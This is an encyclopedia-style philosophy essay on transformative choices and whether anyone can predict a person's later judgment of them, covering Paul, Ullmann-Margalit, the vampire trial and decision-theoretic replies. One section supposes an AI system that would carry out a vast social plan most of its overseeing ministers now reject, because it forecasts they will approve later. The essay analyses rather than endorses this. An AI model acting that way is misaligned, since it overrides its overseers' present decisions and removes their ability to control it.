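# Transformative experience and forecasting one's own future values

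## What a transformative choice is

A transformative choice is one that may change a person so deeply that she later judges it by different values from the ones she used to make it. The standard example is having a first child, and others include emigrating, entering a religious order and getting a cochlear implant. Such choices interest philosophers because, on the usual account of rational choice, a person weighs her options by her own values, which a transformative choice may change. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the topic its present name and shape in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, and philosophers and psychologists have debated it since.

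### The ordinary rule for choosing

The standard rule in decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, is to choose an option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the chooser lists its possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each (its utility) by its probability, and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of rain is 40%. A dry walk with empty hands is worth 10 to her, a soaking is worth 0, and a walk with the umbrella is worth 7 in any weather, since she stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and taking it has an expected utility of 7, so she should take it. If the chance of rain falls to 20%,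 the expected utility of leaving it rises to 8, so she should leave it.

So the rule needs a list of outcomes, with a probability and a value for each. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, grants that real people can only estimate these, and she counts a choice as rational if the estimates are reasonable. But people need something to base their estimates on. The walker can estimate how bad a soaking would be because she has been wet before. A further condition, easy to overlook with umbrellas, is that she should rate a soaking about the same when she comes home as she did when she set out. If her ratings change on the way, there is no single set of values to use in the calculation.

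Some decision theorists do not treat the rule as a method for deliberating. Some economists, for instance, hold only that a person's preferences should be consistent with one another, and do not assume that she consults utilities in her own mind. Paul treats the rule as something a person can follow, at least roughly, and the problem she raises is most serious on that reading.

### Learning something new and becoming someone different

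Epistemic transformation is learning what something is like in a way that is possible only by experiencing it. The stock example, from David Lewis's *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), is Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite does not know what it tastes like, and no description can teach them. Hearing that it resembles Marmite helps only people who have eaten Marmite. For most people, not knowing the taste matters very little.

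Personal transformation is a change in a person's core preferences or values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of Saul, who in the New Testament has a vision on the road to Damascus and becomes the Apostle Paul. His beliefs changed, as did how he lived and what he lived for. A conversion like Saul's presumably also teaches the convert something new. Emigration may be a clearer example of values changing without such a discovery. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* mentions research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. That could happen even to someone who knew quite well beforehand what daily life there would be like.

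A transformative experience, in the full sense, both teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and changes what she cares about. Paul argues that a woman cannot learn what having her first child is like by spending time with other people's babies, because that experience is too different. Exhaustion, hormonal change (in fathers too) and attachment to the child then tend to change what the new parent cares about. She may care less about her career, love her partner more or less, or love the cat less than she did. Paul does not say that this happens to everybody. Some people keep their core preferences, but on her view they cannot know beforehand that they will. The experience is also not equally new to everyone. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman objected that a person who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Paul replied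 that such a person may simply have had the transformative experience earlier.

Saul did not choose his vision, and war and bereavement also change people who never asked for them. In his entry in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020), Marcus Arvan separates transformations that befall a person from those that involve an act of choice. Chosen transformations raise most of the philosophical problems, because someone has to decide beforehand, by some standard, whether to undergo them.

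### The later judgment, and three questions about it

Subjective value, in Paul's sense, is the value of living through an outcome, including what it is like. Outcomes can also have other kinds of value. For example, a person might want a child in order to pass on her genes, and she could know that she had done so without knowing what motherhood felt like. Paul's central claim is that nobody can assign a subjective value to a transformative outcome before living it, so the chooser has to evaluate an option without knowing what its outcome would be worth to her.

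The later judgment is how a person assesses a choice after living with its result. It can differ from how the person felt during those years. Paul cites surveys in which parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average than other adults, though she calls the evidence mixed. But a contributor to Oxford University Press's blog points out that a parent may come to value being a parent so highly that this outweighs the bad parts. Such a parent could report feeling worse from day to day over a decade than her childless sister, and still sincerely say that she would choose to have children again.

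Whether a person's later judgment of a transformative choice can be the test of whether she chose well depends on three questions that are easy to confuse. The prediction question is whether anyone can know that judgment in advance. The interpretation question is whether later approval shows that the choice served her earlier values, or only that those values were replaced. The authority question is whether her later judgment, her present one or some mixture of the two should decide the choice.

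The case of the first child shows how the answers can differ. In a footnote to *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit repeats a story about a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. He had correctly predicted how he would change, and he might have learned from his friends that he would be content with the change. But his contentment is poor evidence that he got what he had wanted, since he had also wanted not to become a man with those tastes. Ullmann-Margalit responds to the question of whether he chose rightly by asking who is posing it, who is answering it, and on whose behalf.

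Suppose a woman has always wanted a close family but has no idea how she will take to motherhood, and finds ten years later that it has given her the closeness she wanted. She could not have predicted her approval, but it does show that the choice served her earlier values. The authority question hardly arises, because she still wants the same thing.

Foresight would not have settled the man's case. Suppose he knows for certain how he would rate each life. Before the child, he rates life as a father at 4 and life without children at 6. If he becomes a father, he will rate fatherhood at 9; if he stays childless, he will still rate that life at 6. By his present values he should stay childless, but by the values he would have as a father he should have the child. If he gives the father's ratings a weight of *w* and his present ones a weight of 1 − *w*, fatherhood scores 4(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, or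 4 + 5*w*, which is more than 6 when *w* is above 0.4. The rule of expected utility does not fix *w*. The calculation also makes the large assumption that a rating of 9 represents as much value after he becomes a father as it did before.

### Where the idea came from

The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick anticipated much of this idea. In *Methods of Ethics*, he proposes that what is good for a person is what he would desire if he had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. Sidgwick adds this condition because people desire champagne that they know will disagree with them, since they foresee the bad effects without feeling them in advance.

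Sidgwick thinks even that is not quite enough once consequences are considered. A man's never regretting what he did does not prove that he acted for his good on the whole, because one of the worst effects of some conduct is that it changes what people want. He may live until death "the life of a contented pig" when he might have been something better. Sidgwick therefore defines a man's good as what he would desire *now*, at the moment of choice, if he could accurately foresee and fully imagine everything that would follow from each course open to him. This answers the interpretation question by treating the absence of regret as weak evidence, and the authority question by favoring the present self. But it assumes a perfect forecast, so it does not address the prediction question.

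Later philosophers turned the idea into theories of well-being. Kurt Norlin (1995), in a review of the philosopher Connie Rosati's work, explains that on a "full information" account, a person's good is roughly whatever she would choose for her own life if she fully grasped, in intellect and imagination, the different courses it could take. Rosati attacked such accounts, partly on the ground that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that the approach was unworkable. He also noticed that a person can be vividly aware of the facts of a case but not appreciate their significance until some experience makes it clear. Daniel Villiger (2024), in a survey also called *Transformative Experience*, counts this remark among the forerunners of Paul's argument.

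The concept also draws on a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind. Frank Jackson's *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986) describes a scientist, Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about the world, including how the brain responds to colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson wanted to refute physicalism, the thesis that the world is entirely physical. He argued that if Mary knew all the physical facts and still had something to learn, then some facts are not physical.

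Lewis, a physicalist, disagreed about what she gains. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), he argued that knowing what an experience is like is an ability, not a piece of information. He had already illustrated the point in a 1983 postscript, where he wrote that someone who knows the taste of Vegemite can easily predict, by imagining it, whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite can't predict his choice this way. He may have other ways, and much of the later debate is about how good they are.

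Paul sets aside the dispute over physicalism and treats Mary's situation as a decision. Before she leaves the room, Mary does not know whether seeing red will delight or terrify her, so it is unclear how she could judge whether she wants to leave. Paul's case depends heavily on imagination failing here, because the chooser is trying to work out the value of an experience by imagining it. Jackson's argument does not depend on this, since he specified that it concerned what Mary knows, however well she can imagine.

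Ullmann-Margalit came to the subject from decision theory. She published a first version of her paper, *Opting*, in the mid-1980s and the better-known one in 2006. Both start from an analogy with physics. Newton's laws hold for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones, and she suggests that decision theory likewise fits only middle-sized decisions. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021) explains the scheme with groceries. Planning the week's shopping is a medium decision, well suited to weighing costs against benefits. Taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes off the shelf is a small one, because there is nothing to weigh. A big decision threatens to change the beliefs and desires a person uses to weigh her options, which Ullmann-Margalit calls her rationality base. *Opting* adds that such a decision is irrevocable, that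 the person knows what kind of decision she is facing, and that she may go on measuring her life against the option she rejected. One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is King Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. She doubted that anyone could make such a decision rationally in the usual sense, and left open whether one could make it reasonably.

The component ideas already existed by 2014. According to Villiger, Paul's contribution was to connect the epistemic change with the personal one and to argue that together they create a distinct decision problem. Ullmann-Margalit describes a chooser whose values will change. Paul's chooser faces this problem too, but she also cannot tell what the new life would be worth to her.

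### An AI system that acts on predicted approval

The same questions arise when an AI system acts for people on a guess about what they will think. Suppose a government runs its public services through a system that can carry out very large plans by itself. Its overseer, the group whose approval its developers built it to seek, is a council of nine ministers. Asking the council about every step would be slow, so the system uses an approval forecast, a prediction of how the council would judge an action, and acts if the forecast is favourable. One possible plan would, over ten years, hand nearly all paid work to machines, pay every household an income, and move most people out of the large cities into small towns with shared kitchens and nurseries. The ministers would live in these towns too. Seven of the nine would refuse the plan if asked today, but the system forecasts that in ten years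 eight of them will be glad it went ahead.

Ullmann-Margalit discussed only personal decisions. She excluded decisions like this one, which people make in an official role and which mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. In our case, most of the people whose lives would change have no say, and even the ministers' say is only predicted.

This forecast is harder to make than a prospective parent's, because she can ask other parents, while no country has ever lived this way. Suppose it is correct anyway. The eight ministers might be glad because the towns gave them the time and company they had always wanted, or because ten years without careers had worn away the ambitions that would have made them object. The count would be eight to one in both cases. Whoever wrote the system's rule has also decided, knowingly or not, whether it forecasts the approval of today's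 council or of the council as the plan would leave it. The wording "Act if the overseer will approve" doesn't specify which, and in this case the plan goes ahead only if the later council's approval is used.

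## The case that neither the chooser nor an observer can know the later judgment

Acting on a forecast that eight of nine ministers will be glad in ten years makes sense only if someone can know a later judgment in advance. Several writers have given reasons to think that often nobody can. Paul argues that the person choosing cannot work out what a transformative outcome would be worth to her. In *Transformative Treatments* (2018), Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy argue that even an ideal experiment on other people would leave an observer unsure what their later approval meant. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that statistics about other people often fail to give a person knowledge even of her own odds. None of them claims that nobody can ever know a later judgment, but together their arguments make the best case for that claim.

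### Imagining a life one has never lived

Applied to the later judgment, Paul's argument about the chooser has four premises:

1. To compare two lives, a person needs at least a rough value for living each of them, and she finds that value by imagining the life from the inside.
2. She can imagine a life well enough to value it only if she has already had experiences of that kind.
3. A transformative outcome brings an experience of a kind she has never had.
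4. The experience may also change her core preferences, and because the change depends on what the experience is like, she cannot know beforehand what her new preferences will be.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that she can't tell what the new life would be worth to her. Given premise 4, she couldn't predict how she will judge that life even with a full and accurate description of it, because she would also need to know the standard she will be using.

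Paul thinks that even if somebody told Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, that she would feel joy at seeing red, she still would not know what that joy is like or how strong it would be. On Paul's view, a prospective parent is in the same position. She may correctly guess that she will love being a parent, but being right would not mean that her guess was a reasonable estimate when she made it.

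Decision theorists have rules for people who are very ignorant, but these rules still require a person to compare the values of the possible outcomes. Under "maximin", she picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and under "maximax", the option whose best outcome is best. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use maximin to order the plain steak over the strange seafood without any idea of the probabilities, because she has eaten good and bad versions of both before. Someone choosing between marmalade and her first taste of Vegemite has no value to assign to the Vegemite. Harman suggested to Paul that such a person could list "it tastes delicious" and "it tastes disgusting" as separate outcomes. Paul answers that these descriptions leave out how delicious or how disgusting it would taste.

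This answer seems too strong for Vegemite, because most adults know roughly how bad a mouthful of food can be and could put some limits on the loss. It is more convincing for parenthood, where Paul thinks nobody without children can set reasonable limits on how good or bad the outcome might be.

### What the argument needs

Villiger identifies three assumptions behind this argument: that utilities are real mental states which a person consults when she deliberates, that subjective value matters to the choice, and that she has to discover this value by imagining. Philosophers have attacked each assumption, but most of them dispute whether the choice can be rational, and a choice can be rational even when its result is completely unknown.

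Theorists who ask only that a person's preferences be consistent do not share the assumption about utilities. On their view, a woman who prefers having a child has no separate utility that she could fail to know. Others hold that decision theory is a standard only for what a person chooses, not for how she reaches the choice. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, imagines someone who takes an umbrella because he dresses as much like Mary Poppins as he can. If taking the umbrella happened to maximise his expected utility, he chose rationally by this standard, however silly his reasoning. Villiger gives a similar example of a person who resolves to try for a child if it rains on her next birthday.

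Paul's argument, as it stands, does not count against either kind of theory. Pettigrew points out that to challenge a theory that assesses only the choice, Paul would have to show that the utility of parenthood does not exist before the choice, and she has shown only that the chooser doesn't know it. She has since moved closer to the stronger claim, saying in a reply that Villiger quotes that a person who cannot grasp what an outcome is like has no real preference about it.

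Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, attributes the problem to what Paul adds to decision theory. Decision theory covers how people should act on the preferences they have, but it does not require them to base those preferences on evidence, as Paul does. Friedman has some sympathy with this requirement. Suppose an ice-cream maker sells two flavours called Abracadabra and Zoolander, and a customer strongly prefers one without knowing what is in either. Something seems wrong with her preference, much as something is wrong with beliefs acquired from a blow to the head, even if they fit together. But if the requirement implies that most people have chosen their careers and families irrationally, Friedman thinks that is an objection to Paul's view and not to decision theory.

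Resolving that dispute would not show whether people can predict how they will later judge their choices. A woman with perfectly consistent preferences may be entirely rational in having a child and still have no idea whether she will be glad she did.

The assumption that subjective value matters is also open to doubt. In a review of Paul's book, Krister Bykvist (2015) observes that a person could refuse to become a vampire because she thinks it immoral, or refuse to join a war because she thinks it unjust, without having to imagine anything. Paul accepts that such choices can be rational, but replies that in many personal choices the unknown subjective value could be high or low enough to swamp everything else. She allows that other considerations can swamp subjective value when little is at stake. If Australia paid tourists a large sum to try Vegemite, a tourist could sensibly take the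 money whatever Vegemite tasted like.

Dropping this assumption lets many choices count as rational, but it helps less with prediction. Villiger notes that a personal transformation may change a person's other values as well as her tastes. Someone who refuses to become a vampire on moral grounds has a good reason today, even if she doesn't know what blood would taste like to her. But if she were bitten anyway, she might lose the moral view too, and then her reason for refusing would be a poor guide to her later judgment.

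The claim that the chooser cannot know, however, depends directly on the assumption about imagining. People clearly know the value of some experiences they have never had. Friedman's example is being mauled by a shark. Someone who has never been mauled lacks what Friedman calls exact phenomenal information, the part of what an experience is like that only the experience can teach. She could conceivably find it ecstatic, but nobody takes that possibility seriously, and Friedman asks why anybody should take similar possibilities seriously about having children.

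Bykvist also argues that if an experience has subjective value for a person because she will care about it, then to predict that value she needs to know only that she will care, and how much, not what the experience is like. He adds that Paul partly concedes this in the afterword to her book, where she says that only some features of an experience bear on its value. A person without children may already know those features from other experiences, such as being badly short of sleep or loving someone who depended on her.

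Paul grants that a chooser could in principle learn what an experience would be worth to her without having it. If a perfect physical duplicate of her had a child first and told her what value to put on it, she could do the calculation without knowing what parenthood is like, which the duplicate could not teach her. Villiger reports a more practical exception, which Paul calls reflective replacement. A person may rely on science instead of her imagination when scientists can predict very accurately how good or bad an outcome will be, as they perhaps can for the long-term effects of heroin.

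Elsewhere, Paul insists on imagination mainly because she thinks a choice should be the chooser's own. She describes Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy, but who decides against having one only because of data indicating that childless people do better. Paul finds this bizarre. Bykvist does not, since Sally wants to be happy and is using the best information about how to be. Either way, Paul's worry is a reason not to choose by the data, but it does not show that the data would mislead Sally about how she will feel. Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovering what the new life is like, which does not require any view on whether the data would mislead her.

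Many of Paul's critics reply that a chooser who cannot imagine an outcome might still learn how she will later judge it from people who have lived through it. The case against prediction succeeds only if it shows that this evidence is also inadequate.

### What other people's lives can show

An observer who wants to advise Sally might try to count how things turned out for others. Paul sorts people into four groups for this purpose. Lucky Parents are better off overall than they would have been without a child, and Unlucky Parents are worse off. She divides childless people the same way. If Lucky Parents far outnumbered Unlucky Parents, and most childless people were unlucky, advising Sally would be easy.

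Each group compares a life somebody lived with one she did not live. An observer can ask a mother how satisfied she is, but not the childless person she would otherwise have been, because that person does not exist. Statisticians call this the fundamental identification problem, and Paul and Healy stress that better data would not remove it. Researchers instead divide people into two groups at random, so that the groups are alike on average, treat one group, and compare the average outcomes. They can then estimate the treatment's average effect, but not its effect on any one person.

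A trial can measure a treatment's average effect without showing how many people it helps. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) gives a medical example in which 49 of every 100 patients recover with treatment and 21 of every 100 recover without it, so the treatment adds 28 recoveries on average. If all 21 patients who would recover untreated would also recover with treatment, it helps 28 people and harms nobody. If none of those 21 would recover with treatment, it helps 49 people and prevents 21 recoveries. Both possibilities, and any in between, would produce the same trial results. A larger trial would estimate the 49 and the 21 more precisely but leave the number of people helped as uncertain as before.

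The same would hold for a trial of parenthood, if anyone could run one. It might show that having children raises the number of satisfied people by 28 in 100, but we still wouldn't know the number of Lucky Parents.

Dawid and Senn argue that a doctor who wants as many recoveries as possible should compare the recovery rates, 49 percent and 21 percent, and treat everybody. They consider it dangerously misguided to base treatment on individual effects that nobody can observe. This seems right for medicine, but it assumes that recovery means the same thing in both groups. If the outcome is satisfaction, and the treatment changes what satisfies people, the two percentages may not measure the same thing. Paul and Healy built their thought experiment around this possibility.

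### The vampire trial

Vampires have begun to appear in North America, and some psychologists want to know what this will mean for humans. They recruit undergraduates and divide them at random into two groups. All the students answer standard questions about vampires, and about whether they would like to be one. Then a vampire with an interest in science bites everyone in the treatment group. (Paul and Healy admit that getting permission from an ethics board may be the most fantastical part of the story.)

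Later, the psychologists question everyone again. The unbitten students have not changed their views. All the bitten students now strongly favour being vampires, though only a minority did before. They describe richer lives, rewarding new sensations and a new sense of meaning, and none wants to become human again.

One explanation is that the bite uncovered and satisfied a preference the students already had without knowing it. The other is that it replaced their human preferences with vampire ones, which life as a vampire naturally satisfies. The students' approval is evidence that the bite gave them what they had wanted all along if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, it is very weak evidence of whether the bite was good for them by the values they had when they volunteered.

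The trial's results cannot favour either of these explanations over the other. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable on the first than on the second. Suppose the psychologists initially think replacement is three times as likely as a hidden wish that all the students shared. Both hypotheses predict that every bitten student will approve and that the unbitten ones will stay as they were. The odds are therefore still three to one after the trial, and testing ten thousand students would not change them.

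Most readers will feel sure that the bite replaced the students' preferences, and Paul and Healy agree. But readers are sure because they already know what vampires do to people, whereas an experimenter usually runs a trial to find out what a treatment does.

Their more realistic example is a course in economics. Researchers have debated since at least the early 1980s whether studying economics makes students more selfish. Selfish students may be more likely to sign up, but a trial that assigned students to the course at random would deal with that. Suppose the trial shows that the course raises selfishness. The course may have indoctrinated the students, or given them the tools to make the choices they had always wanted to make. People would think very differently of the teacher in the two cases.

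Paul and Healy ask if a better-designed experiment could show whether the course draws out students' existing preferences or creates new ones. The researchers could measure selfishness beforehand and randomise separately among the selfish, the average and the generous. They would learn which students the course affects most, but not which of the two processes is responsible. To learn that, they would need to assign students at random to one process or the other, and nobody knows how to do this.

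Asking the students is not enough either. A student who says the course made her more rational may say so because the indoctrination worked. Another who says it turned her into a different person may be embarrassed by how she used to think. People also make peace with what they can't change and avoid admitting regret.

Paul and Healy are right about data on treatments and outcomes taken alone, but observers usually have other evidence. If a bite only revealed wishes the students already had, some of them would probably hate being vampires, because people's hidden wishes presumably differ as much as their open ones. Complete agreement therefore suggests that the bite replaced their wishes, unless there is reason to think they all had the same secret wish. A student's diaries from before the course might also show whether she had long felt uneasy about her own generosity. Paul and Healy allow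 testimony a place in a broader assessment of this kind, and they present the problem as a challenge to find new methods.

The paper also makes a second, less convincing claim, that if the treatment replaces people's preferences, the treated group becomes in effect a new population and the untreated group is no longer a proper comparison. When the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the paper in a 2016 post, *Transformative treatments*, a reader objected that the untreated students still show what the treated ones would have been like without the bite, however much it has changed them. The reader accepted that the trial leaves open whether the bite revealed preferences or replaced them. This position seems right, because the trial does establish that the bite caused the approval. In the same discussion, Paul said the argument was about how to interpret the causal mechanism, which does not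 require the second claim.

### Approval that is easy to predict

The later judgment in the vampire trial is very easy to forecast. Every bitten student approved, so the psychologists could tell the next volunteer with some confidence that she would approve too. The forecast would be good even if it horrified her.

Even the difficulty about individual effects goes away. Dawid and Senn show that the range of possible answers shrinks to a single figure when the outcome of one treatment is certain. Suppose 5% of the unbitten students favour being vampires. All the bitten students do, so the bite must have won over exactly 95% of them and turned nobody against it. The psychologists would then know how many people the bite had changed, and in which direction, but not whether it had revealed their preferences or replaced them.

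The thought experiment is good evidence that approval can be a poor guide to whether a choice served someone's earlier values, though it leaves open how to interpret that approval. Because the approval in it is predictable, it does not support the claim that nobody can foresee the later judgment.

Paul describes her concern in *Transformative experiences* (2015), a discussion on Gelman's blog. She considers a case in which she expects a change to make her unhappy, but good data indicate that she will be happy. Ordinarily, she would trust the data over her own hunch. But if the change is transformative, she wants to know whether she would really be happier or would only have become someone else. She says that this problem remains even when she can use psychology to decide what to choose.

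The doubt about interpretation also affects prediction, because all the students in the trial volunteered. If the vampire's bite replaces whatever preferences a person had, the forecast should hold for anyone. If it reveals a wish that was already there, the forecast may hold only for the sort of person who would volunteer. An observer who does not know which explanation is right can predict what more volunteers would say, but has less reason to be confident about people who would not volunteer.

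### When people turn out differently

Parents judge parenthood differently, so a forecaster needs a reference class, the group of people whose experience he uses to predict what will happen to one person. Moss's argument is about how the forecaster could know that he has the right group.

Moss holds that people can know probabilities as well as plain facts. In Pettigrew's illustration, one person knows that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. Another arrives at the same figure by trusting an expert on coins who, this time, has made it up. Both may have good reasons for the correct figure, but only the first person knows the probability. Moss compares cases like the second to Alvin Goldman's example of a driver in a county full of wooden fronts built to look like barns. If the driver happens to stop at a real barn and believes it is one, he is right, but he does not know that it is a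 barn, because he could not have told it from a fake.

Statistics about other people can leave someone unable to know her own chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on transformative experience illustrates this with childbirth. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who has not decided about the epidural does not know that her own chance is 50%, because she may end up declining it. She at least knows that the epidural matters, whereas the traits that make people take to parenthood may be ones she has never thought to ask about.

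In Pettigrew's example of an adoption, the decision can depend on the person's own risk of being unhappy as a parent. Suppose 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12, and staying childless is worth 0. The parents who are glad of it value it at 4 on average. If *p* is the chance of being one of the unhappy ones, and the mix among the others stays the same, the expected utility of adopting is 4(1 − *p*) − 12*p*, or 4 − 16*p*. At 30% this is −0.8, so the person should not adopt. But if only 10% of people with her temperament and family are unhappy as parents, it is 2.4, and she should. Adopting is the better choice only if *p* is below 25%, so if she knows only that her own risk is between 10% and 30%, she does not know whether she should adopt.

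Moss adds that a probability can give someone a reason to act only if she knows it. This requirement is easy to meet when little is at stake, because fewer alternatives are relevant. A person can choose a spread for her toast based on what other people like. When she is deciding whether to adopt a child, many more reference classes are relevant. What she may then do depends on how decision theory treats a range of probabilities. A permissive rule would allow either choice, because each is best for some probabilities in the range, while a strict rule would allow neither, because it requires a choice to be best for all of them.

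Pettigrew thinks this requirement is too strict. Hardly anyone knows all the causes that affect whether it will rain in the next ten minutes, yet people reasonably act on the chance of rain. He thinks the person considering adoption should include her uncertainty about reference classes in her estimate. If she has good reason to think that 10% and 30% are equally likely to be the figure for people like her, she can use 20%, which gives adopting a value of 0.8. He also notes that Moss's problem isn't specific to transformation. A doctor whose treatment cured 98% of the patients in a trial can't be sure that the figure holds for the patient in front of her.

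This is a persuasive defence of choosing rationally, but it does less to show that anyone can know the later judgment. The 20% is an average over two groups, and the person belongs to only one of them. Moss's argument therefore supports a strong kind of unpredictability, in which the odds are in doubt as well as the outcome. It does so only where people's verdicts vary and nobody knows what the variation depends on.

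More research could make the later judgment easier to predict. Paul wrote in 2015 that studies of well-being were not nearly fine-grained enough to predict which group an individual would join. She also wrote in a footnote that she suspected better studies would be of limited help, because using them takes self-knowledge that people lack before the experience, but she did not argue for this. An outsider, or a computer program trained on many people's records, might identify the relevant trait even if the person herself could not.

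But some of what determines the later judgment does not exist yet, so no one can study it. In the discussion on Gelman's blog, Paul says that parents are transformed by their attachment to the child, which depends partly on what the particular child is like. Before the child exists, no amount of information about the mother includes what the child will be like. Observers could learn how mothers like her respond to different kinds of children and how common each kind is, but this would give them only the odds of a particular judgment.

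Outcomes that nobody has thought of are the hardest to forecast. Villiger mentions a proposal that transformative experience is a case of what decision theorists call awareness growth, in which a person discovers possibilities that were missing from her list. A forecaster can make estimates for every outcome he has listed, but he cannot say how anyone would judge one he has left out. The usual remedy is to ask people who have been through the change what they did not expect. The psychologists had no such reports when the first student was bitten. By the end of the trial they had many, and could say what the next student would think of being a vampire, but they still could not say whether she had wanted to be one all along.

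## The case that this is ordinary uncertainty

The psychologists in the vampire trial could forecast the next student's approval without having been vampires. Many philosophers think people can do much the same with real choices. On their view, someone who does not know how she will judge parenthood is uncertain in the same way as someone who does not know whether it will rain. She can list the possibilities and use the evidence she has to estimate how likely each is.

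### The mystery closet

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, return to Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, and give her a flyer for a funfair. One of the attractions is a "Mystery Closet", where customers have an experience so rare that almost none of them can have had it before. Thousands of people have gone in, every one of them says they greatly valued the experience, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet. But she has excellent evidence that she would value it too, so it would be rational for her to go in. (Other writers call the example the mystery box.)

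How much an experience is worth to someone is separate from what it is like. Mary might prefer sweet food and her guard salty food, even if sugar tastes the same to both of them and so does salt. So a person can learn what an experience is worth without learning what it is like. Most people have no idea what extreme torture is like, but they can rationally refuse a couple of dollars to undergo it, because people who have suffered it have told others how bad it is.

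Behaviour, as well as testimony, can be evidence that an experience is enjoyable. A dog that races along a beach, chases a seagull and wags its tail is plainly enjoying itself, though no human knows what it is like to be a dog. Mary, who has never drunk alcohol, could tell from film of a cheerful drunk that he was having a good time.

Dougherty and colleagues also argue that Paul's original argument, that a person cannot value an outcome she has never experienced, would rule out far too much. Suppose Mary leaves her room and someone asks her on a date. There is some small chance that accepting will one day make her a parent, and to calculate the expected utility of accepting, she must assign a value to that outcome, however unlikely it is. If she can't rationally do that, she can't use expected utility to decide about the date, or about almost anything else. Paul has since narrowed her claim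 to high-stakes choices, but this doesn't obviously help, because a low-stakes choice like going on a date can lead to a high-stakes one.

Paul accepts a good deal of this. She agreed in correspondence that Mary could rationally rely on what the other customers told her. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) also grants that expert advice can supply the value that a chooser cannot find for herself. She objects that such advice does not supply understanding. She could tell a man who has been blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour once he can see, and he still would not know what seeing green is like. The man gets about well by hearing and touch, and he would probably lose much of that skill if he had an operation to let him see. Paul thinks that knowing what sight was like would help him understand why he was willing to accept that loss.

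It seems reasonable for him to want that, but he can make a forecast without it. If nearly everyone who had the operation in his circumstances was glad of it, he would have good evidence that he would be glad too, even if he couldn't say why.

The closet is also an easy case because nothing in the story suggests that it changes the customers' tastes. The vampire's bite gives people new tastes, so unanimous praise from those bitten would be much weaker evidence that Mary would get what she wants now. Dougherty and colleagues accept that life-changing choices often shift people's preferences, and that standard decision theory, which works from present preferences, does not specify how much weight to give future ones. They regard this as an old problem that would exist even if no experience were ever new.

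### Treating one's own values as unknown facts

People who have had an experience rarely agree about it as completely as the closet's customers do. Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* proposes a general method for cases where they disagree. In decision theory, choosers already assign a probability to each possible state of the weather, and Pettigrew has them do the same for their own possible values. A woman thinking about parenthood would list one state in which she becomes a parent and values it highly, and another in which she becomes a parent and values it very little. The description of each state includes what parenthood is worth to her, so she knows its value in each one. She can collect evidence about which state she would end up in, as she can about any other fact she doesn't know.

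Suppose, with made-up numbers, that staying childless is worth 5 to her, and that parenthood would turn out to be worth either 9 or 1. If *p* is the probability that it would be worth 9, the expected utility of having a child is 9*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 8*p*, which equals 5 when *p* is one half. If she has no reason to think she is unusual, she can estimate *p* from what other parents report, without having to imagine being a parent. If 60% of them put parenthood at 9 and the rest put it at 1, having a child has an expected utility of 5.8 and she should do it. If only 45% put it at 9, the figure is 4.6 and she should not.

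A change of reference class can therefore reverse the answer. Suppose the figure is 60% for all parents but 45% for anxious parents. The woman is anxious at work and calm at home, so she can't tell which figure applies to her. This is Moss's difficulty, and Pettigrew's answer, averaging over the possible figures, works here too. If she gives probability *q* to the 60% figure applying to her, and 1 − *q* to the 45% figure, then *p* is 0.45 + 0.15*q*, which is more than one half when *q* is more than a third. So she only has to judge whether *q* is more than a third, without finding out which group she resembles.

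The reference class matters less when the alternative is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes the philosopher McKinnon's argument about people considering gender transition who face severe depression and a risk of suicide without it. They may not know what life will be like afterwards, but they can rationally choose to transition because the alternative is so bad. The same reasoning applies to the parenthood calculation. If staying childless were worth only 2, the woman should have a child whenever *p* was above one in eight, so she should have one whether *p* was 60% or 45%.

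Mixed evidence may also leave room for more than one reasonable estimate. Pettigrew points out that decision theory then doesn't require everyone to make the same choice. Given the same evidence, one woman might settle on 48% and stay childless while another settles on 52% and has a child, and both could be rational. This result suits a theory of rational choice, but it doesn't help either woman predict how she will later judge her decision.

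The values of 9 and 1 also have to be estimated, and people seldom report their experiences in numbers. Dougherty and colleagues imagine Mary learning about durian, a fruit she has never tasted. She reads in a guidebook that many people think it a delicacy and a minority find it disgusting. Her pen pal calls it the king of fruits, and her prison guards don't think it is a big deal either way. Mary can't tell how large the majority is, or how much pleasure to expect from a fruit described as the king of fruits. Getting the size of an outcome wrong can matter as much as getting its probability wrong. If the bad outcome of parenthood were worth −7 instead of 1, having a child would be the better choice only if *p* were above 75%, so 60% would no longer be enough.

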